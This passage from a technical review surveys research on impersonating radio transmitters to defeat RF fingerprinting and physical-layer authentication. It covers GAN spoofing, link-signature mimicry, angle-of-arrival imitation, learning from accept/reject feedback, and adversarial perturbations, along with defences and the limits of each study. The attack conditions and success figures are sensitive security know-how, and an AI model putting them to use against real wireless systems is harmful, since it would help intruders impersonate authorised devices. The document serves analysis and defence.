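where $\epsilon_{\text{adapted}}$ is the adapted model's error rate at the new receiver, $\epsilon_{\text{guess}}$ is the error rate of the guessed labels, and $c$ shrinks as the number of signals grows. If half the guesses are wrong, the bound guarantees nothing. In practice, the method left the three overlapping transmitters partly confused. More transmitters also made the task harder: in a larger test, accuracy at one receiver fell from 84% with 10 transmitters to 71% with 80.

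Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Channel-Robust and Receiver-Independent Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, try to remove the receiver from the fingerprint altogether. They work with LoRa, a long-range radio technology for low-power devices, and convert each signal into a spectrogram, which shows its strength at each frequency over time. On a logarithmic scale, the effects that multiply in the spectrogram become a sum:

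$$\log|Y| \approx \log|G| + \log|H| + \log|F_k|.$$

Here $G$ is the receiver's effect, $H$ is the channel's, and $F_k$ is the signal from device $k$, including its flaws. The approximation requires a strong signal. The network is trained to produce similar features for pairs of signals from the same device recorded by two different receivers. Only $F_k$ is common to the pair, so the network learns to rely on that term.

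The researchers trained this system with two receivers and tested it with six, while a person walked around carrying the ten devices. Accuracy was above 85% at every receiver, though one of the six had also supplied training data. Training on pairs improved accuracy by about 10%. In further tests with small training sets, the cheapest type of receiver was usually the least accurate, which Ma and colleagues attribute to its more variable hardware.

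Another approach translates the new receiver's signals into what the old receiver would have recorded. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels*, train a small network to do this using signals from a single transmitter within range of both receivers. The method exceeded 90% accuracy with strong signals, but only in a simulation of 12 transmitters and three receivers. In October 2026, *TrustAgent-RFF* still described identification across receivers as particularly difficult.

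### Does the fingerprint also carry over to an attacker's receiver?

The Auckland attacker was at a disadvantage because different receivers measure the same transmitter differently. A receiver-independent system is meant to remove those differences. If it works on any legitimate receiver, an attacker's own receiver might also show what the victim's will measure, and a surrogate classifier trained on signals from the attacker's receiver might behave like the victim's. This is an inference, because Yang and colleagues and Ma and colleagues measure how well their systems recognise genuine devices and do not test an impersonator.

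The filter calculation suggests a second risk. In that model, the attacker's equipment changes a replayed signal in the same mathematical way as another receiver would, so a system that ignored every possible filter would also ignore $A(f)$, the attacker's contribution. But that system could not detect the same kind of difference between genuine transmitters. A useful system therefore has to ignore only the variation typical of receivers and keep the variation typical of transmitters, and an attacker's errors could resemble either.

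The risk probably also depends on the method. The methods of Yang and colleagues and of He and colleagues each fit a system to one particular new receiver, using recordings from that receiver, which an outside attacker would not have. Ma and colleagues' system is meant to work on receivers it has never encountered, which could include an attacker's.

The closest available test used unknown devices that were not imitating enrolled ones. In *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-Anchored Joint Adaptation*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that making two receivers' readings agree may also make unknown devices' readings more like those of enrolled devices. They enrolled 37 Wi-Fi transmitters, tested with 77 others, and set the threshold to keep 90% of the enrolled devices' signals. At the new receiver, two existing adaptation methods correctly identified 89–90%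 of the enrolled devices' signals but accepted about 30% of the unknown devices' signals, up from 15–21% at the original receiver.

These figures show that a method can be accurate at a new receiver and still provide poor security. The adaptation was not necessarily the cause, because one method that did not explicitly align the receivers accepted 76% of the strangers' signals. Yao and colleagues' own method accepted only 4.7%, but 28% for the hardest pair of receivers. With a stricter threshold fixed in advance at the original receiver, it accepted under 1% of strangers' signals but rejected a quarter of those from enrolled devices.

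Evidence about the channel is mixed. In *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting*, forgeries that matched the target at a helper's receiver also passed at the victim's, and receiver independence might allow the same kind of carry-over. But when Albousayri and Hamdaoui compared five ways of representing a signal, the most accurate one across locations and channels was also the hardest to impersonate, so a fingerprint that works in more places is not always easier to forge. To settle the question for receivers, someone would have to run the same attack against two versions of a system, one tied to its receiver and one trained to be independent of it.

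## Approximating the channel from a nearby receiver: the spoofing studies of 2019 and 2020

An attacker's receiver not only has different circuits from the victim's but is also in a different place, so it observes the target through a different channel. To reduce this difference, Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Network for Wireless Signal Spoofing*, placed the attacker's receiver right next to the victim's. Their longer paper, *Generative Adversarial Network in the Air* (2020), adds radios with several antennas. All the success rates in both papers come from simulation.

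### A generator and a discriminator in different places

A generative adversarial network is a pair of neural networks that compete during training. The generator turns random numbers into artificial examples, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. In the standard formulation, the two networks push the same quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right].$$

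Here $x$ is a real example, $z$ is the random input, $G(z)$ is the artificial example, and $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an example is real. The discriminator raises the quantity by classifying examples correctly, and the generator lowers it by making examples that the discriminator classifies as real.

The generator and discriminator normally run on one computer, but Shi and colleagues put the generator in the attacker's transmitter and the discriminator in the attacker's receiver. The receiver picks up signals from both the target and the attacker's transmitter, and reports to the transmitter whether it classified each of the transmitter's signals as genuine. After training, the receiver is no longer needed, and the transmitter sends its generated signals to the victim.

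At first, the attacker doesn't know how the target encodes data, what flaws its hardware has, or how the channel between target and victim alters the signal. The attacker also knows nothing about the victim's classifier and gets no feedback from it, so this is a black-box attack by NIST's definition.

The attack requires more than the label suggests. The attacker must know where the victim receiver is, place a radio next to it, and collect signals known to come from the target. The attacker's receiver also has as many antennas as the victim's, and in the simulation its discriminator takes the same kind of input as the victim's classifier. A real attacker would have to find out or guess what that input is.

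### Random, replayed and generated signals

The victim's classifier decides only whether a signal comes from one authorised transmitter. It wrongly rejected 7.3% of that transmitter's signals and wrongly accepted 7.9% of random signals from other transmitters, which is the baseline for an attack without imitation. It accepted 36.2% of replayed signals and 76.2% of generated signals.

The signal model helps explain the gap. In the single-antenna simulation, transmitters differ only in the strength and phase of the signals that reach the victim. For a given piece of data with phase $\varphi$, the target's signal arrives with phase $\varphi + \theta_T + \theta_{TV}$, where $\theta_T$ is the shift that the target's hardware adds and $\theta_{TV}$ is the shift along the path to the victim. A replayed copy keeps $\theta_T$ but arrives by a different route, as in the ETH Zurich tests, and the attacker's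 hardware adds its own shift. The generator can learn to produce the right total phase without separating the target's hardware shift from the path shift.

The 2019 study's main weakness as evidence about radio fingerprints is that it models the target's hardware as one constant phase shift, which the channel can imitate or cancel. It leaves out carrier frequency offset, I/Q imbalance and amplifier distortion. Karunaratne, Krijestorac and Cabric (2020), in *Penetrating RF Fingerprinting-based Authentication with a Generative Adversarial Attack*, also object that the 2019 study has only one authorised transmitter and gives little information about how it simulated fingerprints. The 76.2% rate therefore shows that the method can copy a mixture of channel and hardware effects, mostly from the channel.

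Neither paper reports a bit error rate, so it is unclear whether the attacker could send a chosen message. The 2020 paper includes tests on real processors, which produced a signal in under a millisecond, but the tests measured only computing time and involved no radio transmission.

### Position and movement

The simulated target stood 10 units (undefined in the papers) from the victim receiver. The attacker's transmitter stood on a line through the target, perpendicular to the line between the target and the victim. Shi and colleagues trained the attack with the transmitter at several points on this line. They also trained it with the transmitter 10 units from the target, then moved the transmitter without retraining.

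| Distance from target | Average strength at victim, relative to the target's | Success when trained there | Success when trained at 10 units, then moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 98.6% | not tested |
| 10 | 50% | 76.2% | 76.2% (no move) |
| 11 | 45% | not tested | 65.2% |
| 15 | 31% | 75.6% | 61.0% |
| 20 | 20% | 54.6% | 56.2% |

If the attacker transmits at full power, the strengths follow from the simulation's rule that average power falls with the square of distance. The attacker's full power equals the target's, so the attacker cannot make up for a longer path. Some of the decline is therefore unrelated to how well the attacker imitates a fingerprint.

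Moving one unit lowered the attack's success rate by 11 percentage points, and moving another nine units lowered it by only nine more. At 20 units, an attack trained at that position did no better than one trained elsewhere. The 1.6-point difference is probably due to chance, since the published percentages are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests about 500 test signals. At that distance, the weak signal seems to have mattered more than having trained at a different position.

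### Antennas on each side

Extra antennas helped the attacker or the victim, whichever had them. Extra antennas on the target hurt the victim, because a target with several antennas sends a more complex signal, which the victim's classifier found harder to recognise. When the victim had one antenna, the share of random signals it accepted rose from 7.9% to 14.7% as the target went from one antenna to four.

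| Target's antennas | Victim's antennas | Attacker's transmitting antennas | Replayed signals | Generated signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 36.2% | 76.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 47.6% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 45.8% | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 33.2% | 62.0% |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 37.4% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 69.4% | 95.4% |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 69.8% | 80.8% |

Generated signals succeeded less often when the victim receiver had four antennas, but their success rate never fell below 62%. Their advantage over replayed signals was 40 percentage points when every radio had one antenna and 11 points when every radio had four.

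### Why the attacker's receiver has to be close

The attacker cannot measure what arrives at the victim receiver, so the nearby receiver serves as a substitute. A simple calculation shows when the substitution works. Use the earlier notation, in which $X$ is the target's signal and $H_{TV}$ is the channel from target to victim, and let $N$ stand for the nearby receiver. Ignore noise and receiver hardware, and suppose that training has succeeded perfectly, so that the attacker's signal $S$ looks exactly like the target's at the nearby receiver:

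$$H_{AN}\,S = H_{TN}\,X.$$

The victim receives $H_{AV}\,S$ and expects $H_{TV}\,X$. These are equal only if

$$\frac{H_{AV}}{H_{AN}} = \frac{H_{TV}}{H_{TN}}.$$

When the two receivers are almost in the same place, both ratios are close to 1, so the condition holds. When they are far apart, there is no general reason for the ratios to agree, though they may by chance.

Shi and colleagues placed the attacker's receiver 0.1 units from the victim's in the main tests, then tried positions up to 10 units away. Success ranged from 60.6% to 97.8% and did not fall steadily with distance. At least one of the more distant positions did better than the original. The papers model each link as a random channel whose average strength is set by distance, and they give no rule that makes neighbouring receivers' channels similar. It is therefore hard to tell how much the receiver's closeness contributed to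 the 76.2% success rate.

Unlike real receivers, the simulated ones also add no flaws of their own. Later studies changed the positions the attacker needs. Karunaratne and colleagues put the attacker's transmitter near the legitimate ones. In *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting*, the helper can be far from the victim receiver, because the system under attack relies on channel-resistant features.

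### Imitating the channel itself

Some systems authenticate the channel on purpose. *Near-Field Physical-Layer Authentication Under Impersonation Attacks* (El Hassani, Senigagliesi and Chorti, 2026) distinguishes device-based methods, which check hardware, from channel-based methods, which check how the signal travelled. Limits on imitating a location signature do not apply to imitating a hardware fingerprint. An attacker using an ordinary radio in the target's exact position could pass a location check but fail a hardware check, and one using a perfect copy of the target's hardware elsewhere could do the reverse.

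One channel-based method uses link signatures. Reflections make several delayed copies of a signal arrive at the receiver, and the pattern of these copies, called the link signature, depends on where the two radios are. The receiver measures it with a training sequence, a series of symbols it knows in advance. One such scheme relied on the assumption that an attacker could produce the target's link signature only from the target's exact location.

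Liu and Ning (2011), in *Mimicry Attacks against Wireless Link Signature and Defense using Time-Synched Link Signature*, showed that this assumption was wrong. If $x$ is the training sequence, $h$ the channel and $n$ the noise, the receiver gets

$$y = h * x + n,$$

where the asterisk here means that the delayed copies add together. The receiver works out $h$ from $y$ on the assumption that the sender transmitted $x$, but an attacker can transmit something else. An attacker who knows the training sequence, roughly what the target's signal looks like on arrival, and the channel from the attacker to the receiver can compensate for the difference between the two channels. The receiver then calculates the target's link signature from the attacker's signal.

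To get this knowledge, the attacker places a sensor near the receiver, much as Shi and colleagues later did. Liu and Ning tested the idea with software-defined radios at 2.4 GHz. A sensor 2.6 metres from the receiver recorded a signal similar to the receiver's, while one at 6.5 metres recorded a clearly different one. Liu and Ning compared only average amplitudes, but a close imitation also needs the right phases.

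In the main experiment, the victim receiver acted as the sensor and gave the attacker its measurements. Without imitation, the system detected 91% of the attacker's signals and wrongly rejected 9% of the target's. With imitation, it detected 59% and wrongly rejected 40%, which is only slightly better than guessing. Because the measurements came from the victim's own position, the experiment doesn't show how much less effective the attack would be with a sensor some distance away.

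Liu and Ning's defence makes the training sequence unpredictable and uses timing to catch forwarded signals. It restored detection to 94%, with 6% false alarms. However, the transmitter and receiver must share a secret key, which brings back some of the cryptography that physical-layer authentication is often meant to avoid.

How close the attacker's receiver must be depends on the surroundings. Designers of link signatures usually assume that channels become unrelated once two receivers are more than half a wavelength apart, about 6 centimetres at 2.4 GHz. He, Dai and colleagues warn in *Is link signature dependable for wireless security?* that this assumption can fail, for example where there is little scattering. *The security of link signature* notes that real-world experiments have found closely related channels at much larger separations. A receiver a few metres away might therefore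 work for the attacker in an open hall but not in a cluttered office.

### Angle, distance and cooperating transmitters

A receiver with a row of antennas can check where a signal comes from, because the wave reaches each antenna at a slightly different time. For a distant transmitter, these differences depend only on the angle of arrival. *Leveraging Angle of Arrival Estimation against Impersonation Attacks in Physical Layer Authentication* (Pham, Senigagliesi and colleagues, 2025) studies this far-field case, in which a single-antenna attacker needs to match only the angle.

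In the near field, the wavefront is noticeably curved, so distance matters too. El Hassani and colleagues approximate the path from a transmitter at distance $r$ and angle $\theta$ to the antenna at position $y_m$ along the row as

$$d_m \approx r - y_m \sin\theta + \frac{y_m^2}{2r}\cos^2\theta.$$

The first term is the same for every antenna, so it drops out when the receiver compares their signals. The second depends on angle, and the third also depends on distance but shrinks as $r$ grows. To match the target at every antenna, a single-antenna attacker must therefore be at the same angle and distance from the receiver as the target. This holds even if the attacker knows everyone's position and the antenna layout. The proof assumes that the approximation above holds and that the antennas are no more than half a wavelength apart.

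In the study's simulation with 16 antennas at 2.18 GHz, the near field extended to about 15.5 metres, but distance already had only a weak effect at around 10 metres. The result also concerns perfect imitation, whereas a real receiver has to tolerate some error. The study measures the mismatch but does not test which mismatches a receiver would accept.

An attacker with several transmitters has more options. Kim, Min and Jeon (October 2026), in *On the Performance of AoA-Based Physical-Layer Authentication Under Multi-Source Impersonation Attacks*, analyse the far field, with a direct path from every transmitter. If the receiver's antennas are at most half a wavelength apart, perfect imitation is possible in just two cases:

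- at least one of the attacker's transmitters has the same angle as the target;
- the attacker has at least as many transmitters, all at different angles, as the receiver has antennas.

The second case works because a receiver with $M$ antennas measures $M$ values at once, and $M$ transmitters at different angles can together set all of them. An attacker with no transmitter in the target's direction would need at least 16 precisely coordinated transmitters against a receiver with 16 antennas. Kim and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the target's angle exactly, and note that reflections might offer further opportunities.

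Their receiver digitises each antenna's signal separately. Cheaper designs combine the signals in analogue circuits before digitising them, which discards some of the information about direction. In *AoA-Based Physical Layer Authentication in Analog Arrays under Impersonation Attacks* (2024), Srinivasan, Senigagliesi and colleagues found that attackers who know how such a receiver combines the signals can falsify the angle it measures.

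## Learning from accept or reject alone: the UCLA study of 2020

The attacker that Shi and colleagues simulated learned from its own receiver, which had to be next to the victim's. Karunaratne and colleagues, of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), designed an attacker that needs no receiver of its own beside the victim's. It sends a signal, sees whether the victim's fingerprinting system accepts or rejects it, and uses the result to adjust the next signal.

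### How much each answer reveals

The system in this study has one receiver and a neural network that decides only whether a signal comes from an authorised transmitter. The receiver sends that decision back to whoever transmitted. The attacker knows the modulation and pulse shaping that the authorised transmitters use, which determine how bits become a waveform, but knows nothing about the network. The attacker also doesn't need recordings of the authorised transmitters, whereas the attackers in the ETH Zurich, Auckland and spoofing studies had to listen to the target first.

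The attacker uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward when the outcome is good, and gradually favours the actions that earn the most reward. Here an action is a slight distortion of the attacker's own signal, and the reward is an acceptance.

Earlier attackers got much more out of the classifier. Let $f(z)$ be the score a classifier gives to a received signal $z$, where a higher score means a better match. Depending on the threat model, an attacker might see any of these:

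$$\nabla_z f(z), \qquad f(z), \qquad \mathbf{1}\left[f(z) > \tau\right].$$

The gradient shows how the score would respond to a small change in each part of the signal, but an attacker needs a copy of the network to calculate it. The score itself shows whether a change helped and by how much. The decision is 1 if the score exceeds the threshold $\tau$ and 0 if it doesn't, so improving the signal doesn't change the decision until the score crosses the threshold.

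In *Hacking the Waveform*, Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues (2020) studied a white-box attacker, who uses gradients, and a black-box attacker. Under their threat model, the black-box attacker learns only the name that the classifier assigns, or one bit of information from the receiver's acknowledgements, but the method they built and tested uses the full set of scores, one for each enrolled device. Karunaratne and colleagues accept that the method could in principle work with one bit, but point out that nobody had evaluated it that way. They consider both gradients and scores unrealistic, since the most an attacker can expect from a real system is a yes or a no.

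Access to the classifier's scores was enough for an attacker to impersonate a radio. Restuccia and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise five software-defined radios of one model, and it identified them correctly 59% of the time. Impostors that sent their own unmodified signals passed for their chosen targets 20% of the time, the chance rate with five devices, and replaying recordings raised this only to 30%. The attacker that learned from scores reached 79%, and 97% when the researchers allowed larger changes to the signal, both higher than the classifier's 59% accuracy on the genuine radios.

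The white-box attacker faced a much larger system, with 500 Wi-Fi devices and simulated channels. It could imitate some of the ten devices the classifier recognised best, with success rates of 28%, 35% and 62% for three of them, against 0.2% by chance. It could not imitate the ten the classifier recognised worst. This makes sense for a closed-set classifier, because a device name that it seldom assigns even to the device's own signals will seldom be assigned to a forgery.

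### Ten simulated transmitters, then eight radios

The UCLA team first simulated ten authorised transmitters that differed only in how their amplifiers distorted the signal. They tried one channel that added only noise and another that also added fading, overlapping echoes, and errors in timing and frequency. Each packet carried random bits, so the attacker had to learn a distortion that worked for any message.

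Before the attacker learned from the system's responses, the system accepted its signals less than 10% of the time in most conditions. Over the simple channel, the rate was about 7% when the signal was weak and close to zero when it was strong. After the attacker had learned, the system accepted nearly all of its signals over both channels when the signal was at least 100 times stronger than the noise (20 decibels). Learning helped much less with the weakest signals, which were about three times stronger than the noise.

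The researchers judged their classifier by how rarely it accepted the attacker at the start. This measure doesn't include how often it rejected genuine devices, so it is unclear whether a stricter threshold would have rejected too many of them.

The researchers also capped the distortion, because the receiver still has to decode the message. The attacker succeeded more often when the cap was looser. The cap is only a rough substitute for a bit error rate, which the study does not report.

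The second test sent signals over the air, using eight cheap software-defined radios of the same model. Six were authorised transmitters, one was the attacker and one was the victim receiver. Success rose with the permitted distortion, much as it had in the simulation at moderate signal strength. The spoofing papers of 2019 and 2020 had no such test.

The test conditions still favoured the attacker. A single computer controlled all eight radios and passed the decisions to the attacker internally, so the feedback never had to cross a radio link. The authorised transmitters stayed silent during the attack. Every radio also sent the same fixed sequence during training, so it is unclear how well the result holds on real hardware when the message varies.

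### Did the attacker learn a fingerprint?

An attacker who learns only whether its signals are accepted might copy an authorised device's radio fingerprint, or find some other distortion that the network happens to accept. To find out which, Karunaratne and colleagues trained the attacker against one network and then tested its signals on others that recognised the same simulated transmitters. A real copy of a fingerprint should fool all the networks about equally well.

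The UCLA study trained two networks for each of three designs. The first design gives a single yes or no. The second picks one of the authorised devices or "outsider", and the third makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each authorised device.

| Attacker learned against | Accepted by the two single-decision networks | Accepted by the two pick-one networks | Accepted by the two device-by-device networks |
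|---|---|---|---|
| First single-decision network | 99.9%, 99.9% | 51%, 55% | 55%, 45% |
| Second single-decision network | 100%, 100% | 28%, 89% | 22%, 36% |

The study concludes that the attacker learned adversarial examples (signals that exploit a classifier's weaknesses) rather than fingerprints. The results rule out a faithful copy but not a partial one, because the other designs still accepted between 22% and 89% of the signals, which the study describes as a significant increase. Different designs may also rely on different parts of a fingerprint, in which case even a good copy of some parts would fool some designs more often than others.

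The distinction hardly matters to the attacker, who can use any signal in the acceptance region, but it matters more to the defender. Retraining a network of the same design would probably not have helped, since both single-decision networks accepted nearly all the signals. Switching to another design would usually have blocked a large share of them, at least until the attacker started learning again.

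### The price of learning from one bit

In one simulation, over the simple channel with a strong signal, learning took about 100 rounds of 256 decisions each, or about 25,600 in total. Karunaratne and colleagues calculate that an attacker could spread these over 24 hours, at one every 3.4 seconds. This is very little traffic, since a packet may last only a millisecond.

The true number could be larger, because the count of 256 per round is right only if the attacker transmits once at each step, and the method allows averaging several transmissions. But the total is for a near-perfect success rate, and an attacker who accepted a lower rate would need fewer decisions.

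Information theory explains why a decision teaches so little. If the system accepts a fraction $p$ of the attacker's signals, each answer carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This reaches its maximum of one bit when half the attempts succeed. At an acceptance rate of 7% it is about 0.37 bits, and at 0.1% it is about 0.01. All 25,600 answers together therefore carry at most 25,600 bits, or roughly three kilobytes.

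A system that rejects nearly everything gives an attacker very little to learn from at first. This looked like a serious obstacle in the ETH Zurich study, but the UCLA result shows that a patient attacker can overcome it. When the signal was strong, the system almost never accepted the unmodified signals, but it must have accepted some of the distorted versions often enough for the attacker to learn from them.

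### What has to stay true while the attacker learns

The attack requires the system to answer every sender, including those it rejects, for thousands of attempts. The researchers call such a receiver cooperative and say they plan to study one that "does not provide feedback endlessly". For that case they propose an additional receiver under the attacker's control, which would bring back the equipment they had removed.

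The environment must also stay fairly static, as the authors acknowledge in their 24-hour estimate. The attacker learns to pass through one channel to one receiver, so if someone rearranges the room halfway through, earlier answers may mislead the attacker. The simulated channel did vary from signal to signal, so the attack can cope with some change of a kind that was present during learning. The study doesn't test how the attack performs when conditions drift over a day, or whether signals that work on one day still work on the next.

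A third assumption is that the attacker stands near the authorised transmitters, which are close together and far from the receiver, so that all their channels vary in the same way. This is meant to make the network distinguish transmitters by hardware alone. *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting* objects that attackers seldom share the channel conditions of legitimate users. The objection is fair, but it may matter less here than for an attacker who works from a copy. Each decision reflects the attacker's actual channel to the victim, so an attacker elsewhere might also adapt to that channel if it stays the same, though nobody has tested this.

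The attacker only has to pass as any one of the ten authorised devices, so it can aim for whichever part of the acceptance region is easiest to reach. A system that also checked the fingerprint against the identity claimed in the packet would be harder to fool. Karunaratne and colleagues think their method could impersonate a chosen device, but they did not try it. Restuccia and colleagues achieved their 97% against chosen targets, so the two headline results differ in the attacker's goal as well as in the feedback the attacker receives.

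### Feedback as something a defender can withhold

The UCLA attacker starts with almost no knowledge of the classifier and learns, from accept or reject decisions alone, to produce signals that the classifier accepts nearly every time. Even a careful threat model can omit this feedback. Feng and Sehatbakhsh record it as the input to this attack but do not include it among the eight assumptions they ask researchers to state.

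It is hard for a system to hide its decisions from an attacker. Restuccia and colleagues note that an attacker could infer the decision from an acknowledgement or a request to resend, and a missing acknowledgement is as informative as a refusal. To reveal nothing, the system would have to behave the same way towards accepted and refused senders. It could acknowledge every packet and discard the bad ones, but then a genuine device refused by mistake would not know to try again. An attacker who wants network access will also eventually find out whether the network provides it.

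Limiting the number of decisions is a more modest step. If a system gave an unknown sender only ten decisions an hour, 25,600 decisions would take 107 days, and the environment would have to stay fairly static throughout. But if the system counts decisions by claimed address, an attacker can change addresses, and if it blocks an address after too many refusals, an attacker can use this to lock out the genuine device.

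A system could also look for the attack in its own records. An attacker who spaces out the attempts can hide the volume of traffic, but the records would still show thousands of refusals. The best recent evidence on this comes from image classifiers. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) report in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that attackers who see only a classifier's decisions often need tens of thousands of very similar queries. Their defence looks for groups of similar queries, then checks whether the classifier's scores depend on earlier scores, as they do when an attacker adapts to each answer. It detected every attack sequence, with false alarms in at most 6% of cases, compared with 42% for an existing system.

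These figures may not carry over to radio. Genuine devices repeatedly send nearly identical preambles, so a detector that relied on similarity alone would flag them all. Their scores may also rise and fall together as the channel changes, which could look like an attacker adapting. Lee and colleagues add that attackers can evade some detectors by spreading queries over several accounts or changing them randomly.

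No study since 2025 appears to have run the UCLA attack against a fingerprinting system that limits or hides its decisions. In their theoretical framework, Zhang and colleagues recommend protocols that "limit feedback leakage", but they do not measure how much this would help. The problem rarely arises in some settings, such as satellite communication, where *SATversary* treats a feedback loop with the ground station as "usually not feasible" for an attacker.

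Attackers can also learn from feedback other than accept-or-reject decisions. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Beamforming Feedback as a Novel Attack Surface for Wi-Fi Physical-Layer Security*, attacked systems that identify a device by its radio channel rather than its hardware. Wi-Fi devices routinely send unencrypted reports about the channel so that an access point can aim its signal, and an eavesdropper can use these reports to reconstruct what the authentication system measures. The attack succeeded over 93% of the time on the first attempt against devices with one antenna, and 73% of the time within five attempts against devices with several. An earlier attack that guessed the channel typically needed more than 50 attempts. Limiting the number of decisions would have done little to stop the new attack, because the useful information came from the channel reports.

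Some attackers need no answers from the victim. Ma and colleagues doubt that a victim would cooperate with repeated queries, so they use surrogates instead. In the collusion study, a helper with the same classifier supplies the verdicts. Albousayri and Hamdaoui's attacker uses separate hardware and has no access to the victim's classifier.

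## From full knowledge of the classifier to none: the LoRa study of 2025

An attacker who cannot query the victim's system has to practise on a substitute. To test how well this works, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran adversarial attacks on classifiers that identify LoRa devices, first with full knowledge of the classifier and its training data, then with less and less.

### What the attacker knows in each setting

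The study separates knowledge of the victim's model from knowledge of its data, which gives four settings.

| Setting | Victim's model | Victim's data | What the attacker uses instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | known | known | nothing |
| Grey-box 1 | known | unknown | surrogate data |
| Grey-box 2 | unknown | known | a surrogate model |
| Black-box | unknown | unknown | surrogate data and a surrogate model |

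To build a surrogate, the attacker records signals from some devices and trains a network to tell them apart. The attacker then designs the attack against that network and hopes it transfers, meaning it also works on the victim's network.

Even the black-box attacker had some advantages. The surrogate systems converted signals into the same type of channel-resistant spectrogram as the victim's system, and the researchers recorded every device with the same model of receiver. The Auckland results suggest that a different receiver could have made the surrogate less useful to the attacker.

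Ma and colleagues used two groups of ten LoRa devices. The first group had five boards of one model and five of another, and the second had ten more boards of the first model. Each device stood two metres from the receiver in an office, with nothing between them, and the researchers describe the signals as ideal.

The study trained three types of neural network. A convolutional network (CNN) detects local patterns in the spectrogram, as image classifiers do. The other two, LSTM and GRU, are recurrent networks, which process the spectrogram as a sequence in time. All three were closed-set classifiers and identified devices correctly more than 92% of the time on recordings from different days.

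### A perturbation for one signal or for all

The attack adds a small disturbance, called a perturbation, to the signal that the classifier examines:

$$x' = x + v.$$

Here $x$ is the signal after processing, $v$ is the perturbation and $x'$ is what the classifier receives. The perturbation-to-signal ratio compares their powers, $P_v$ and $P_x$, in decibels:

$$\text{PSR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_v}{P_x}.$$

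At −30 dB, the perturbation has a thousandth of the signal's power.

An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate small changes to a particular signal that would push the classifier towards a wrong answer. The perturbation is different for every signal, so the attacker needs the signal before starting the calculation. That is possible with a stored file. In a live transmission, noise and the channel make each received packet slightly different, and the packet has gone by the time the attacker has recorded it and worked out how to alter it.

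A universal perturbation avoids this problem. The attacker uses a large set of recordings to find a single disturbance that misleads the network on most of them, then applies it unchanged to future packets. Ma and colleagues therefore used only universal perturbations in their grey-box and black-box tests.

A universal perturbation must work on every signal, so it fits each one less well. At −40 dB, when the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier, perturbations made for individual signals misled the LSTM and GRU networks nearly every time. Universal ones misled the LSTM about 80% of the time and the GRU about 60%.

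### Full knowledge: choosing the name

An attacker with full knowledge of the classifier, using a separate perturbation for each packet, cut the CNN's accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2% in an untargeted attack at −30 dB. Random noise of the same power had hardly any effect, so the drop came from the perturbation's design rather than its power.

Making the CNN assign packets to a chosen device took more power. The researchers picked one target device and measured the share of packets that the CNN assigned to it.

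| Perturbation-to-signal ratio | Perturbation's power as a share of the signal's | Packets assigned to the target |
|---|---|---|
| −30 dB | 0.1% | 21.3% |
| −25 dB | 0.3% | 71.6% |
| −5 dB | 32% | 98.9% |

If the ten devices sent equal numbers of packets, the classifier would assign about 10% of them to the target without any attack, so the first result is only about twice the baseline. The last result required a large perturbation, with almost a third of the signal's power. Both powers refer to the classifier's input, so the ratios don't directly show how strongly an attacker would have to transmit.

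At −5 dB, the researchers also made each device the target in turn. The attack worked for most pairs of devices, though not equally well. For example, when device 3 was the target, the CNN classified 85% of device 1's packets as device 3's.

Ma and colleagues conclude that an adversary could pass for any device the system recognises, including the most privileged one. But they altered packets from enrolled devices, so their test represents an insider, who uses one authorised device to pose as another, better than it represents an outsider. An outsider would start with an unenrolled radio, whose signal might be farther from the target's acceptance region.

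### Surrogates and the 90% ceiling

Universal perturbations worked nearly as well as in the white-box case when the attacker knew the model but trained it on surrogate data. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the two sets of recordings, which came from the same ten devices at different times. When the attacker also had to use a surrogate model, the attack still misled the LSTM network on 88.2% of packets at −30 dB. This surrogate closely resembled the victim's network, with one layer half the size.

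However much power the researchers added, success levelled off at 90%. If $K$ devices send equal numbers of packets, the untargeted success rate is

$$1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Pr(\hat{y} = k \mid y = k),$$

where $y$ is the true sender and $\hat{y}$ is the name the classifier gives. A strong universal perturbation drowns out the differences between signals, and the classifier gives every packet the same name. Call that device $c$. The probability in the sum is then 1 for device $c$ and 0 for all the others, so the success rate is $1 - 1/K$, or 90% with ten devices. The missing 10% are packets that really came from device $c$.

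A perturbation made for one signal can exceed this ceiling because it can also make the classifier attribute device $c$'s packets to another device. The white-box attack reduced the CNN's accuracy to 5.2% this way.

Random guessing would give the same error rate, but under a strong universal perturbation the classifier attributes every packet to device $c$. This is a kind of impersonation, although the attacker did not choose device $c$, and the surrogate may favour a different device than the victim's network does.

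### How well attacks transfer between networks

The researchers then designed universal perturbations on six networks, two of each type, and tested each perturbation on all six. The surrogate and victim networks were trained on the same group of devices.

| Network used to design the attack | Success against CNNs | Success against LSTM and GRU networks |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 90% on the same network, 52–57% on the other CNN | 65–86% |
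| LSTM or GRU | 49–87% | 87–90% |

Ma and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the networks are, since LSTM and GRU are both recurrent and a CNN is not. The figures only partly support this. The two CNNs differed by just two layers, yet attacks transferred between them less well than in seven of the eight pairings from a recurrent network to a CNN. The recurrent networks are hard to compare with each other because nearly all of those results were at the maximum.

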